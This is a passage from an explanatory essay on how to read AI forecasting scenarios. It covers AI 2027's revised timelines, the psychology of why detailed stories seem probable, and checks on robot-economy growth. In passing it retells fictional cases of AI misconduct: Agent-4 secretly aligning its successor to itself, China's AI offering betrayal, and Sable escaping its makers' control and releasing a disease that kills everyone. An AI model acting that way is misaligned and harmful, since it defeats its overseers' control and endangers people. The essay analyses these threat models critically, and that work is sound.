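The blog Second Thoughts argued that 65% was too generous because it mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data centre construction. The measure most relevant to takeoff is how much AI speeds up research, and the project's own estimate of that was only 17% of what it had predicted. This was a good objection, because a world with all of the predicted data centres but little of the predicted speed-up would not be on course for an intelligence explosion. A member of the project replied that the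 AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast, which suggests that the systems were doing useful work.

The authors also calculated that if the world kept to 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Later, then sooner

The authors' personal forecasts never quite matched the story, and they have moved a good deal since publication. In the AXRP episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. According to Astral Codex Ten, that median had slipped to 2028 by publication, and the others expected things to take longer still. Scott Alexander suggested there that readers treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, faster than about four in five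 possible futures.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

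The milestones changed along with the dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's forecast for an automated coder moved to mid-2028 and that Lifland's median moved by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The later forecasts use a superhuman AI researcher as the milestone, which applies the same sort of test to research staff and is harder to reach. The November forecast therefore puts this harder milestone in 2027, although as recently as April Kokotajlo had expected the automated coder in mid-2028.

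The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up. By their estimate, this puts AI's help with research five months ahead of the scenario. Nine months earlier, in February, it had been the measure furthest behind.

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Either something improbable had happened, METR's estimate was too high, or the model was wrong. The forecasters mostly blamed the model and listed possible faults, but reached no firm conclusion about which was responsible.

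They used several methods to forecast again when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The AI Futures Model gives February 2027 if they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate. The closeness of these dates is less reassuring than it looks because nearly all the methods depend on METR's assessment or on figures from Anthropic. If Anthropic turns out to be unusual, or METR has misjudged the cause, most of the forecasts will be wrong together.

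AI 2027's authors all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance of an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They published quickly because they considered it urgent. In the same post, they warned that the modelling might contain errors and called for a pause or slowdown.

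Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of the evidence but disputes the step from automated AI research to superintelligence. METR's assessment concerns AI that automates AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often agree that this may come soon, but they think progress will then slow because AIs need hard-to-collect data from fields outside AI research. METR's measurements don't test whether that slowdown will happen. Tadepalli also suspects that part of the acceleration came from more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training.

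His first point applies to the takeoff model. In its estimates, people would need 114 of the 118 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence. Almost all the evidence that shortened the forecasts is about the other four years.

Other people changed their forecasts in the same direction as the AI 2027 authors. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also collects the views of many sceptics. All of these people were reacting to the same report, so the number who changed their minds adds little to the evidence in it.

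### The slowdown ending as science fiction

Most arguments about AI 2027 have been about its dates, but in 2026 one reader analyzed it as hard science fiction, looking for the assumptions its plot requires. On this reading, the slowdown ending depends on Safer-4, a superintelligence that people can align, meaning that they can give it the goals they intend, and that grants every wish without unwanted consequences. The reader also complained that AI 2027 leaves out the possibility that aligning a superintelligence might be impossible, perhaps because the story would then have only two outcomes, in which people either build one and die or don't build one.

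The text supports the first of these claims. Every good outcome after April 2028 depends on Safer-4 being on the committee's side. Safer-4 negotiates with China's AI, which offers to betray China and asks what Safer-4 would give in return. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation accurately to the White House. If it had lied, the treaty would have been as much a sham as the one in the race ending.

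AI 2027 gets from the untrustworthy Agent-4 to Safer-4 through three intermediate models. Safer-1 is misaligned, but it has to think in English, so researchers can read its plans. They try many ways of training it, read the resulting thoughts, and keep what works. This gives them Safer-2, which the scenario describes as both readable and aligned. Safer-2 then helps people oversee Safer-3, which they can no longer fully read, and Safer-3 designs Safer-4.

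The first half of this sequence at least describes a method. The method works only if the AI's written reasoning reflects what the AI is really doing, and researchers can test this on present systems. The second half depends on trusting each AI's assurance that a more capable one is safe. By the time Safer-4 arrives, AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe.

AI 2027 acknowledges that alignment could fail, so the complaint that it ignores failure is only partly fair. It says that opinions inside OpenBrain are mixed, that the researchers have one chance, and that if they are wrong they won't find out until it is too late. In the same ending, DeepCent tries a quick alignment method, which fails. But the scenario leaves out the possibility that no method could work. It raises the doubt about Safer-4 in April 2028, and three months later Safer-4 tells its Chinese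 counterpart that its alignment training succeeded. Nobody in the story has independently confirmed this, and the reader knows it is true only because the ending stipulates it.

Both endings of *AI 2027* assume that alignment is possible, and they differ in who manages it first. In the race ending, Agent-4 plans to align Agent-5 to itself, which the scenario describes as a difficult technical problem that Agent-4 is able to solve. Consensus-1 later carries out its makers' wishes just as faithfully. If no one could align a more capable successor, Agent-4 would lose control of the future too, and an AI whose goals nobody had chosen might kill people.

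The slowdown ending also requires the committee to vote to slow down, which it does by a margin of two. The government must merge OpenBrain's American rivals into it without a court fight, and a few powerful people must resist using the AIs to seize control. Alignment is the biggest assumption, but an aligned Safer-4 would not by itself bring about the elections or the peace in the story.

### Plan A, and what people take from the story

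*AI 2027* says twice that its slowdown ending is not a recommendation. Its authors published their recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In that plan, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and to let each side verify the other's compliance. Rodriguez and Cox explain in their introduction to a podcast about the plan that superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people work on alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Co-author Thomas Larsen says in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) that the aim is for development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

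Different standards therefore apply to the two works. If nobody signs such a deal, *AI 2027* might still turn out to be accurate. The lack of a deal wouldn't prove Plan A wrong, because Plan A isn't a forecast. The important questions about Plan A are whether inspectors could detect cheating and whether the two governments would ever agree.

People understandably confuse the story in *AI 2027* with a prediction. *AI 2027* describes its scenario as one of many possible futures, but also as the authors' best guess, with predictive accuracy as their goal, and its title names a single year. In November 2025 the authors added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that they didn't know when advanced AI would arrive, that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely, and that their median estimates were later.

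It is easy to confuse the most likely year with the median. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, each of the next four years 15%, and everything after that the remaining 20%, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the median falls in 2029 and there is an 80% chance that 2027 is wrong. A story has to be set in a particular year, and someone who has read thousands of words about what happens in March, June and September of that year will probably remember it better than a note about medians.

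According to Rodriguez and Cox, the scenario has had millions of readers, including the American vice president, JD Vance. Nobody seems to have surveyed how many of them mistook it for a prediction of one particular path, but the authors thought the mistake common enough to need a correction. They don't always help readers avoid it. The subtitle of their November 2026 update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", makes more sense to someone who took 2027 as the original forecast than to someone who had read the caveats.

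The models help a careful reader because they turn a disagreement about whether the story feels too fast into one about particular numbers. titotal could dispute how quickly doubling times shorten, and Tadepalli can say which of three steps he doubts. The authors can also find out that they were wrong, as they did in November, when the measured speed-up fell in a range to which their model had given a probability of less than 4%. If the story had no numbers, the same result might not have seemed to conflict with it.

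But the models cover only the dates. They don't estimate whether Agent-4 would turn against its makers, how the committee would vote or whether Safer-4 would keep its word, and those events determine whether the scenario ends in extinction or a settled solar system. If a superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027, the timelines forecast will deserve much of the credit, but the arrival won't be evidence for one ending over the other.

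## Why detailed stories feel more probable than they are

*AI 2027* follows one chain of events month by month, and each detail makes the chain easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described. A world in which Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027 and OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder in March is only one of the many worlds in which somebody builds a superhuman coder. In general, a combination of events can't be more probable than any of its parts:

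P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. Psychologists have studied this fallacy since the 1970s and have also tested whether imagining an event, or reading a story about it, changes what people believe. No published experiment seems to have used hard science fiction about AI, so applying the results to "Tinker" or AI 2027 requires some guesswork.

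### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both this suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group's average was more than three times as high, even though the two events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) also reports similar results for two other pairs of questions.

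| Who answered | Outcome | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and USSR suspend relations | 0.14% | 0.47% (Russia invades Poland) |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% (oil prices rise dramatically) |
| 245 students | A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% (a Californian earthquake causes it) |

Different people judged the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. A forecaster who had never thought of Poland might reasonably raise the probability of a diplomatic break after hearing about a possible invasion. Wei Dai hoped to get this kind of insight from fiction. On this reading, the people who judged the outcome alone made the mistake, because they had overlooked a way it could happen.

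That defence fails when one person sees both versions. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Experts did no better in their own field. When internists ranked symptoms by likelihood, an average of 91% put an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. Real money didn't help much either. Of 125 students who could win $25, 65% bet on a sequence of die rolls that contained a shorter sequence they could have chosen, so their bet could win only if the shorter one did too.

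Causes seem to be especially persuasive. In one problem, 58% of students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the corresponding mistake when the age and the heart attack belonged to different men. In another problem, students thought a suspect was more likely to have killed an employee when the question supplied a motive, that he wanted to stop the employee talking to the police. Novelists and scenario writers routinely supply causes and motives.

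The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear if the question asks for frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that the error rate fell from 65% to 25% when they asked how many of 100 men had had heart attacks, instead of what percentage.

In 2021 Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues tested the question again in a preregistered study of 1,032 people. The effect appeared for Linda even when people estimated frequencies, but not for a second character, James. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, records the result as mixed. The Linda effect is therefore real, but it doesn't occur with every description. Both descriptions were personality sketches, so the study doesn't show whether today's forecasters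 would repeat the mistake made in Istanbul.

### Imagining an event

Before the 1976 American election, John Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory. In another study, also reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it didn't change their predictions of the team's record. Asking students to also explain the imagined event made no further difference.

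In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. Afterwards they believed more strongly that the event they had imagined could happen to them, according to a chapter by Sherman, Cialdini, Schwartzman and Reynolds. The researchers also visited people at home and either described the benefits of cable television or asked them to imagine enjoying it. When a company later offered subscriptions, about 47% of those who had imagined having cable signed up, compared with about 20% of those who had only heard about its benefits.

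Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Doing so made the disease seem more likely when its symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. This suggests that a clear story about superintelligence could make readers too confident that its events will happen, while a confusing one could make them too doubtful.

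Imagining an event repeatedly may also make it seem more plausible. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, had 30 students imagine encounters with people they knew, then rate how plausible each was from 1 to 5. They had imagined some of the encounters once that day and others four times. Repetition raised the average rating for unpleasant encounters from 2.27 to 2.77 and for pleasant ones from 2.47 to 2.81. The average for neutral encounters rose only from 2.66 to 2.79, which could easily be chance. The students whose ratings rose most also tended to report bigger increases in detail, ease and arousal, though the experiment can't show that these caused the rise.

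Larger studies with predictions registered in advance have given less support to the idea that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Bø and Wolff (2019), in *A Terrible Future*, asked some of their 277 participants to picture themselves in a restaurant abroad as explosions and shooting began nearby. This group rated the risk of terror attacks no higher than participants who thought about terrorism in general terms or only answered the questions. One explanation was that terrorism is already so vivid that imagining it adds little. Bø and Wolff (2020), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, therefore tested floods and extreme temperatures, and again found no effect.

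Risk combines how likely something is with how bad it would be, so these results don't directly contradict Carroll's. But they give some reason to doubt that a vivid story will make readers much more worried. The evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more likely is weaker than the evidence for the Linda effect, and the effect of imagining may occur only for some events and some questions.

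### Absorbed readers

*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) studied how becoming absorbed in a story, a state it calls transportation, affects what readers believe. The main text was "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death. In the first experiment, with 97 students, the more absorbed readers thought stabbings were more common, scoring 11.35 on an index of violence against 10.26 for the others. Telling readers the story was fiction made little difference to how absorbed they were or what they believed.

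This comparison can't show that absorption changed anyone's beliefs, because people who already thought the world was violent might have found the story more gripping. To check this, Green and Brock measured another 50 people's beliefs weeks before they read the story, and those beliefs didn't predict how absorbed they became. In their fourth experiment, with 258 people and a different story, they used reading instructions to make some readers less absorbed, and those readers' beliefs moved less towards those in the story.

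In their second experiment, with 69 people, the more absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes. A reader gripped by Gwern's account of HQU may therefore be less likely to notice that a billion scattered devices can't work together like one data centre.

People also pick up factual errors from fiction. In *Learning facts from fiction* (2003), Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger gave people short stories that contained claims about the world, some of them false, and then tested their general knowledge. The readers repeated errors from the stories, and some believed they had known the false answers before the experiment. In 2006 Marsh and Lisa Fazio found that warning readers about errors didn't help, and neither did making the stories easier to read, which should have left more attention for checking. Readers repeated fewer errors when they had to press a key each time they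 noticed one, but they still repeated some.

A story may add the most credibility to the claims its plot depends on. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) reviews work by Michael Dahlstrom, who found that readers were more likely to believe a claim if it caused later events in the story, and that the difference lasted two weeks. A story's essential premises nearly always cause later events. If the result applies to hard science fiction, readers will be most inclined to accept the assumptions they most need to check. Green and Appel also report evidence that stories reduce people's attention to the quality of arguments, so a story helps someone with a weak argument more than someone with a strong one.

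*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined 37 studies with 7,376 people and found a correlation of 0.17 between seeing a story and holding beliefs that fit it. This means the average person who saw the story would agree with it more than about 63% of those who hadn't, where 50% would mean no effect. Results were mixed on whether it matters that a story is fictional. In health communication, *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen and colleagues, 2015) found a correlation of only 0.063 across 25 studies with 9,330 people, for which the equivalent figure is about 55%. Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed stories, which include most of the AI stories that forecasters discuss, did not. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, another meta-analysis, found that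 statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do.

The closest experiment to science fiction about AI used an episode of *The X-Files* that involves aliens, secret technology and a plot to take over the world. In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) expected the episode to make viewers believe more in conspiracies, but found no such effect in studies of 78 and 166 people. The viewers had probably seen many such plots and had no reason to think the writers were trying to be accurate. AI 2027 differs on both points. Forecasters wrote it and present it as their best guess.

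These results suggest that stories persuade people, but usually only a little. A small average effect can still matter if a scenario has millions of readers or if someone reads dozens of similar ones. Nobody has measured how much a hard science fiction story changes a reader's probability of a fast takeoff, although this would be easy. Researchers could give one group the story, another group a list of its premises and a third group neither, then ask all three to estimate that probability.

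### Probabilities that add up to more than 1

Forecasters often recommend writing several scenarios so that people don't fix on a single future. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring experts' political predictions, found that this can lead people to overestimate the scenarios' probabilities. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes exercises in which specialists thought through a range of scenarios, for example about whether Quebec would leave Canada. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave could add up to more than 1, even though only one of the scenarios could happen. The effect was strongest among the experts he called foxes, who draw on many different ideas and whose ordinary forecasts were better than those of experts with one big idea.

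Suppose an expert starts by giving Quebec's secession from Canada a 30% chance and Canada's survival 70%. She then reads three detailed stories about secession and gives them 25%, 20% and 15%, a total of 60%. She gives two stories in which Canada survives a total of 75%. Her probabilities now add up to 135%. Dividing them all by 1.35 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance of secession is now 44%, although she has learned nothing new about Quebec. Part of the increase comes from how many stories people happened to write about each outcome. There are many detailed stories in which AI takes over the world and few in which it remains moderately useful for fifty years, because stories of the second kind would be hard to sell.

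Tversky and Kahneman recommended scenarios for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned that they can be highly misleading as the main way of estimating probabilities. Yudkowsky, whose own stories have strongly influenced this subject, gives a similar warning in *Burdensome Details*. He imagines a futurist who predicts an arms race with China, and asks how the futurist knows it will be China, since each such detail needs its own support.

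### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that a story needs five things to happen, and that each has an 80% chance if the ones before it have happened. The chance of all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

If a story has seven steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has a 21% chance. Most readers would call each step likely, yet the whole story probably won't happen. This is a good reason not to plan around one particular scenario, but a much weaker reason to dismiss its outcome, which may not need those steps.

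Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this point in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The middle of the book tells the story of Sable, an AI that a fictional company runs overnight on 200,000 chips to work on hard math problems. Sable develops aims its makers didn't intend. It gets copies of itself out of the company's control, gathers money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease, and in the end everyone dies. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these events as one route to an end they consider predictable, not as the route they expect. Similarly, someone who plays chess against a far stronger program can expect to lose without knowing which moves will do it. In *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, part of the book's online supplement, they apply the same distinction to the distant future, where they consider the details a "hard call" and the broad transformation an easier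 one.

The arithmetic can support them. If there are ten independent routes to an outcome and each has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The outcome is more likely than not even though each route to it will probably fail, and people tend to miss this. Tversky and Kahneman observed that scenarios make a plan with a few likely steps seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. Sable's story could therefore make Sable's exact route seem too likely and extinction by some route seem too unlikely.

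But the 65% assumes that the routes are independent, and routes to an AI takeover usually aren't. Suppose all ten require that a very capable AI has goals its makers didn't intend, and that this premise has a 40% chance of being true. If it is true, each route has a 25% chance of working, so each still has a 10% chance overall. The chance that at least one works is now

0.4 × (1 − 0.75^10) ≈ 38%

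Adding more routes cannot raise the probability above 40%, because they all depend on the same premise. Another fifty ways for Sable to make money or design a virus would hardly change it.

The chess comparison has a similar gap. People can predict the winner because they have seen strong programs beat weaker players in a huge number of games, but nobody has such a record for superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument that the AI would have dangerous goals, would benefit from getting rid of humans and would be too capable for people to stop. They make that argument in the chapters before the story, and the book's conclusion depends on it. The story about Sable adds little evidence for it.

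### How to make anything look unlikely

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead in the opposite direction. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave him about a 2% chance overall. Trump won. One result doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but Yudkowsky uses the example to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into stages, gives each a modest probability and multiplies them into a tiny one.

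Multiplying the probabilities of a story's stages can make its outcome look less likely than it is. A candidate who survives the first three stages of a race is probably stronger than people thought, so the estimate of his chances at the fourth should rise. Some stages may be unnecessary, because he could win another way. People are also reluctant to say that a step is 99% likely, even when it is. If a commute has ten stages and each is given a 90% chance of success, the chance of reaching the office comes out at 35%, which is far too low for someone who gets there every morning. A 99% chance of arriving requires about 99.9% for each stage.

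The table shows how much the connections between steps or routes matter. Each percentage in it is the overall chance of one step or route, without assuming anything about the others.

| What the story depends on | Lowest possible chance | If independent | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of five steps, each 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| All of seven steps, each 80% | 0% | 21% | 80% |
| At least one of ten routes, each 10% | 10% | 65% | 100% |

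If five steps are each 80% likely, the chance that all of them succeed reaches its maximum of 80% when they succeed or fail together, for instance because they all depend on whether AI research keeps accelerating. It falls to 0% when exactly one of them always fails. With ten routes that each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 10% when they all work in the same scenarios, and 100% when exactly one works in every scenario. Both sides in an argument about AI can choose the assumptions that suit them, so sceptics who multiply the probabilities of steps and pessimists who count routes should explain how those steps or routes are connected.

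### "That's just a film"

To avoid being misled by stories, some people reject anything that resembles one. *Isn’t this AI stuff just science fiction?* points out that science fiction "can mislead you because you assume it's true", but also because you assume it's false. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine President Roosevelt reading H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs before receiving Einstein and Szilard's 1939 letter, and then dismissing the letter as science fiction.

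Both mistakes treat fiction as evidence, which Yudkowsky warned against. But screenwriters prefer dramatic ideas, so a resemblance to a film might justify a little extra suspicion. Suppose 60% of false ideas about future AI end up in films, compared with 40% of true ones. If an idea had a 20% chance of being true, finding it in a film would lower that to about 14%. That drop is a reason to look more closely at the idea, but it is far too small to reject it.

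In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the critic Dejan Grba makes the sound objection that fictional AI can supply metaphors but not valid foresight, because it is drama made for popular consumption. Yudkowsky would largely agree. Grba also makes the weaker objection that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work is full of "science-fictional tropes", but an idea's appearance in fiction doesn't show whether it is wrong. More usefully, he complains that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how a superintelligence might take over without explaining how it would arise. Readers can check this claim, and the book's second chapter is in fact about possible paths to superintelligence, though Grba could still argue that none of them is convincing.

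The dismissal of American missile defence as science fiction needed better reasons. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a system to stop nuclear missiles, and the next day Senator Edward Kennedy attacked his "Star Wars" schemes. The name stuck, and many people treated the resemblance to the film as an objection in itself. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel examined the lasers and particle beams that such a system might use. It found that every existing candidate needed to improve at least a hundredfold in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it. The doubters were right about those weapons, but they could not have known that from the resemblance to the film.

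## How to test a story's premises

Readers can check a story about AI much as the physicists checked Reagan's missile defence plan, by comparing what the story requires with what already works. The table gives eight steps for doing this. The first three need only the text and a little time, so it makes sense to take the steps in order.

| Step | Problems it catches | Problems it misses | How a failure shows |
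|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the story as premises and a conclusion | Claims that readers remember but the author never made | False premises that the author states clearly | The conclusion needs a premise that isn't in the text |
| Mark the essential premises by deleting each in turn | Details that feel important but change nothing | Premises that can replace each other | The outcome hangs on something the story only asserts |
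| Sort the premises by the four kinds of claim | Evidence of the wrong kind, such as a mechanism offered in support of a date | Poor evidence of the right kind | "Could" in one chapter becomes "will" in the next |
| Check quantities against physics and engineering | Impossible or ruinously expensive numbers | Premises without numbers | A figure is wrong by a factor of ten and the plot needs it |
| Look for steps the author skipped | Missing suppliers, permits and delays | Steps that the reader doesn't know about either | Something appears that nobody had time to make |
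| Vary one premise at a time | Fragile outcomes | Premises that interact | A small, reasonable change reverses the ending |
| Write an equally careful story with the opposite outcome | Confidence that comes from the telling | Mistakes that both stories share | The new story fits the known facts just as well |
| Turn what remains into dated forecasts | Vagueness and hindsight | Events that come too late to be useful, or that nobody would survive to score | No event by any date would count against the story |

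### The claim about robots

*AI 2027* gives numbers for its robot economy and shows some of the reasoning behind them, so it is a good example to work through. In the race ending, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028. Superintelligent AI directs factory construction there, and officials waive most regulations. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month.

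*AI 2027 as sci fi* describes the boom as GDP "doubling in the span of months". The scenario itself is more precise, giving the zones a doubling time of about a year if they had to supply themselves and a shorter one while they can buy from the human economy. An appendix says growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or 32 times. The world economy now doubles roughly every 20 years, so this speedup implies a doubling time of seven to eight months.

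The claim is also about the robot economy, which starts small. A zone with one factory doubles when somebody buys it a second one, and the rest of the world hardly notices. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. AI can do the work of managers and engineers, and robots can do nearly all physical work.
2. Whoever is in charge puts nearly all the output into more robots and factories.
3. A robot and its share of a factory produce enough to repay their cost within about a year.
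4. Energy, minerals and construction keep up.
5. Therefore the robot economy doubles in about a year or less.

Removing a premise from the plot shows whether it matters. The arms race can be removed because profit might drive the same investment. More surprisingly, superintelligence can be removed too, since published estimates put the doubling time at about a year with human-level AI and ordinary robots. Superintelligence is essential only for the doublings every few weeks that the scenario suggests might follow.

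The premise about "nearly all physical work" can also be weakened a little. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow about 20-fold before it ran short of people. Damon Binder, a physicist at the funder Coefficient Giving, makes this point in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). At one doubling a year, 20-fold growth takes a little over four years.

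The premise of reinvestment is harder to weaken. A commenter on one of Binder's posts wondered who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that automated factories can keep building factories whether or not any human wants the product. That is physically possible, but somebody has to want the factories. In the scenario, the motive is first the arms race and later the AIs' own goals.

The premises need different kinds of evidence because they concern both whether it is possible for robots to do nearly all physical work and how much of the output people or AIs are likely to reinvest. Arithmetic can test what follows from the costs and delays. Setting the boom in 2028 adds a claim about timing that this arithmetic doesn't support.

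### A robot that pays for itself

In the simplest model, all output goes into making more robots and factories:

growth rate = net yearly output / cost of capital

doubling time = 0.69 / growth rate

Suppose a robot and its share of a factory cost $100,000 and yield $70,000 a year after materials, energy and repairs. The growth rate is then 0.7 a year, and the economy doubles in about one year (0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.7). Doubling in three months requires a growth rate of 2.77, so the robot would have to yield about $277,000 a year, or the robot and its share of the factory would have to cost only about $25,000.

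New factories also take time to build. With a delay between spending the money and getting the first output, the formula becomes

growth rate = (net yearly output / cost of capital) × e^(−growth rate × delay)

because the factories opening today used up the output of an earlier, smaller economy. The table changes the illustrative case one premise at a time, as Dennett advised for intuition pumps. Its last row changes two at once.

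| Change to the illustrative case | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| People consume half the output | 24 months |
| Robot and factory cost twice as much | 24 months |
| Every investment takes six months to start producing | 15.5 months |
| Each robot yields $277,000 a year | 3 months |
| Each robot yields $277,000 a year, and every investment takes six months to start producing | 6 months |

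The last row shows why varying one premise at a time isn't always enough. The delay adds less than four months to the illustrative case, but it makes the faster economy take twice as long to double. For that economy to double in three months despite the delay, each robot would have to yield about $1.1 million a year. Anyone who expects very fast growth therefore also has to assume very fast construction.

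The result also depends on what counts as capital. In *AI industrial takeoff part 1* (2026), Binder considers a $30,000 humanoid robot that works around the clock at a job worth $30 an hour. It earns about $260,000 a year, enough to cover its price in six weeks. If the simple model includes these robots but no factory, their number doubles every four weeks. The model then omits the steel, machine tools and electricity needed to make more robots, which account for most of the cost of growth.

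Another weakness of dollar figures is that they depend on today's prices. Employers pay $70,000 a year for work because workers are scarce. If a billion robots were available, the same work would be worth far less, although the robots would still lay just as many bricks. A better calculation has to measure physical output, such as the number of bricks laid.

### Published estimates

Binder's calculation comes close to doing that. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, so that making steel counts as demand for ore, coal and electricity. He adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, replaces the workers with robots and computers, and finds the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. He assumes no new technology beyond the automation.

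This economy doubles in 1.2 years if factories run at emergency levels, and in nine months if every plant runs every hour of the week. Both estimates account for costlier mining and some construction delays. If people consume part of the output, the example doubling times rise to 2.2 years and 1.2 years, respectively.

| Case | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| World economy today | About 20 years | *AI 2027* |
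| Countries that developed especially fast, such as China | Sometimes under 10 years | *AI 2027* |
| World growth ten times as fast as now | About 2 years | Calculated from the first row |
| Automated industry, with some consumption | 1.2 to 2.2 years | *AI industrial takeoff part 1* |
| Automated industry, everything reinvested | 9 months to 1.2 years | *AI industrial takeoff part 1* |
| Robot economy in the scenario | 7 months to a year | *AI 2027* |
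| Some plants and insects | Weeks | *AI 2027* |
| Bacteria | Hours | *AI 2027* |

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines the tenfold case against nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and compares it to the acceleration of the Industrial Revolution. The scenario goes about three times further.

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought also published work on an industrial explosion, which Binder lists among the estimates that agree with his figure of about a year. The scenario's appendix basically agrees with the treatment in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). This agreement is some evidence, but it is weaker because these people read one another's work, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his. Binder's calculation is the best evidence of the group because other people can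 rerun it with the same public tables. He found comparable results with data from other rich countries.

The biological figures show that matter can copy itself very quickly, but an alga only has to make another alga. A robot economy has to make ball bearings, transformers and computer chips, and carry them between factories. In the scenario, this economy might eventually resemble a new kind of alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. Starting from one cell a micron across, that takes 88 doublings, or 44 days, so two months is long enough, but only if every cell gets enough light and nutrients, as with the algae in the discussion of "Tinker".

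No growth rate can last forever, and Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* makes this point about AI. A reader who finds a growth rate in a story should therefore also look for what ends the growth.

### Energy, minerals and construction

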